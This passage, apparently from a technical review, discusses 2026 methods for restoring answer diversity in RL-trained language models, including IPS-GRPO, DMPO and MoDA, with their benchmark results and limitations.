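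The broader claim in the Olmo abstract therefore goes beyond its evidence. But the 66.8% figure also comes from only one task and one model family, and it compares amounts of variety, so we don't know whether the recovered poems resemble the ones the base model would have written. A user who asks an ordinary question still gets the default answers, which lack variety. A prompt for several answers might also stop working after prolonged one-sided training, as Dierking and colleagues' steering prompts did. Running verbalized sampling on the Olmo checkpoints, with the same tasks and measures, would settle much of the disagreement.

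### Training for several good answers

Several methods from 2026 build variety into the reward. Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the share of the current group of samples that have the same outcome. Suppose sixteen samples contain twelve correct answers of kind A, three of kind B and one of kind C, each with a starting reward of 1. After the division, each A gets 1.33, each B 5.33 and the C 16. Each kind receives 16 in total, so being common no longer helps. In theory, each outcome's probability settles in proportion to its reward before the division. The method caps the largest rewards to keep training stable.

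The IPS-GRPO method was tested on puzzles with a known set of valid answers, such as finding every causal diagram that fits some data. It recovered 44% of the valid answers in causal puzzles, compared with 16% for ordinary GRPO. The figures were 90% and 32% for reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and 61% and 10% for logic puzzles.

The method needs a way to tell when two texts count as the same answer. If we applied it to stories and treated every text as a separate outcome, each would appear once in sixteen samples, so all the rewards would grow by the same factor and the method would have no effect. It also cannot reward an answer that the model never produces.

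In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the narrowing to reverse KL, contrary to GX-Chen and colleagues. Their method, DMPO, adds a penalty when the model's relative probabilities within a group of sampled answers differ from a target that rises with reward. They tested it on hard optimisation problems such as finding short routes, where a valid answer is easy to improve on. On problems given as text, DMPO's solutions averaged 43.9% of the quality of a reference solver's, against 40.1% for GRPO. On problems given as images, the figures were 43.1% and 38.4%.

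These scores measure the quality of the solutions and only indirectly their variety. They also provide only limited support for the diagnosis. In a further test, training on the matching penalty alone scored 38.5%, practically the same as GRPO, so correcting the supposed cause was not enough to produce the gain. The penalty is a squared error, which Li and colleagues chose because forward KL can make training unstable.

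Tasks like writing stories or proposing research ideas have no list of valid answers to recover. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a method for such tasks called MoDA. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, once under each instruction from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Each answer earns a bonus for differing in meaning from the most similar of the other five, but only if a reward model scores it above a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. Without a role number, the trained model gives a single answer as usual.

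The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on three benchmarks, each with its own quality scale.

| | Semantic diversity, before → after | Quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench (creative prompts) | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| HypoBench (hypotheses from data) | 0.14 → 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| PreScience (ideas for papers) | 0.16 → 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 |
| NoveltyBench, with written reasoning | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
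| HypoBench, with written reasoning | 0.16 → 0.88 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| PreScience, with written reasoning | 0.14 → 0.19 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

Role numbers without the training produced much less variety. A version trained only on the diversity bonus was the most varied, but its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks collapsed when it used the roles. The full method raised average accuracy on those benchmarks from 62.9% to 73.2% when the model answered without roles or written reasoning, so the extra variety did not reduce general ability.

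The quality threshold doesn't exclude every weak answer. With written reasoning, the answers on NoveltyBench became almost unrelated to each other, and quality fell by almost a third. In an example from *Forty Shades of Blue*, a user asks for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles produced six different titles, including *The Great Gatsby* but also *The Night Fire*, a recent crime novel that fits the request much less well.
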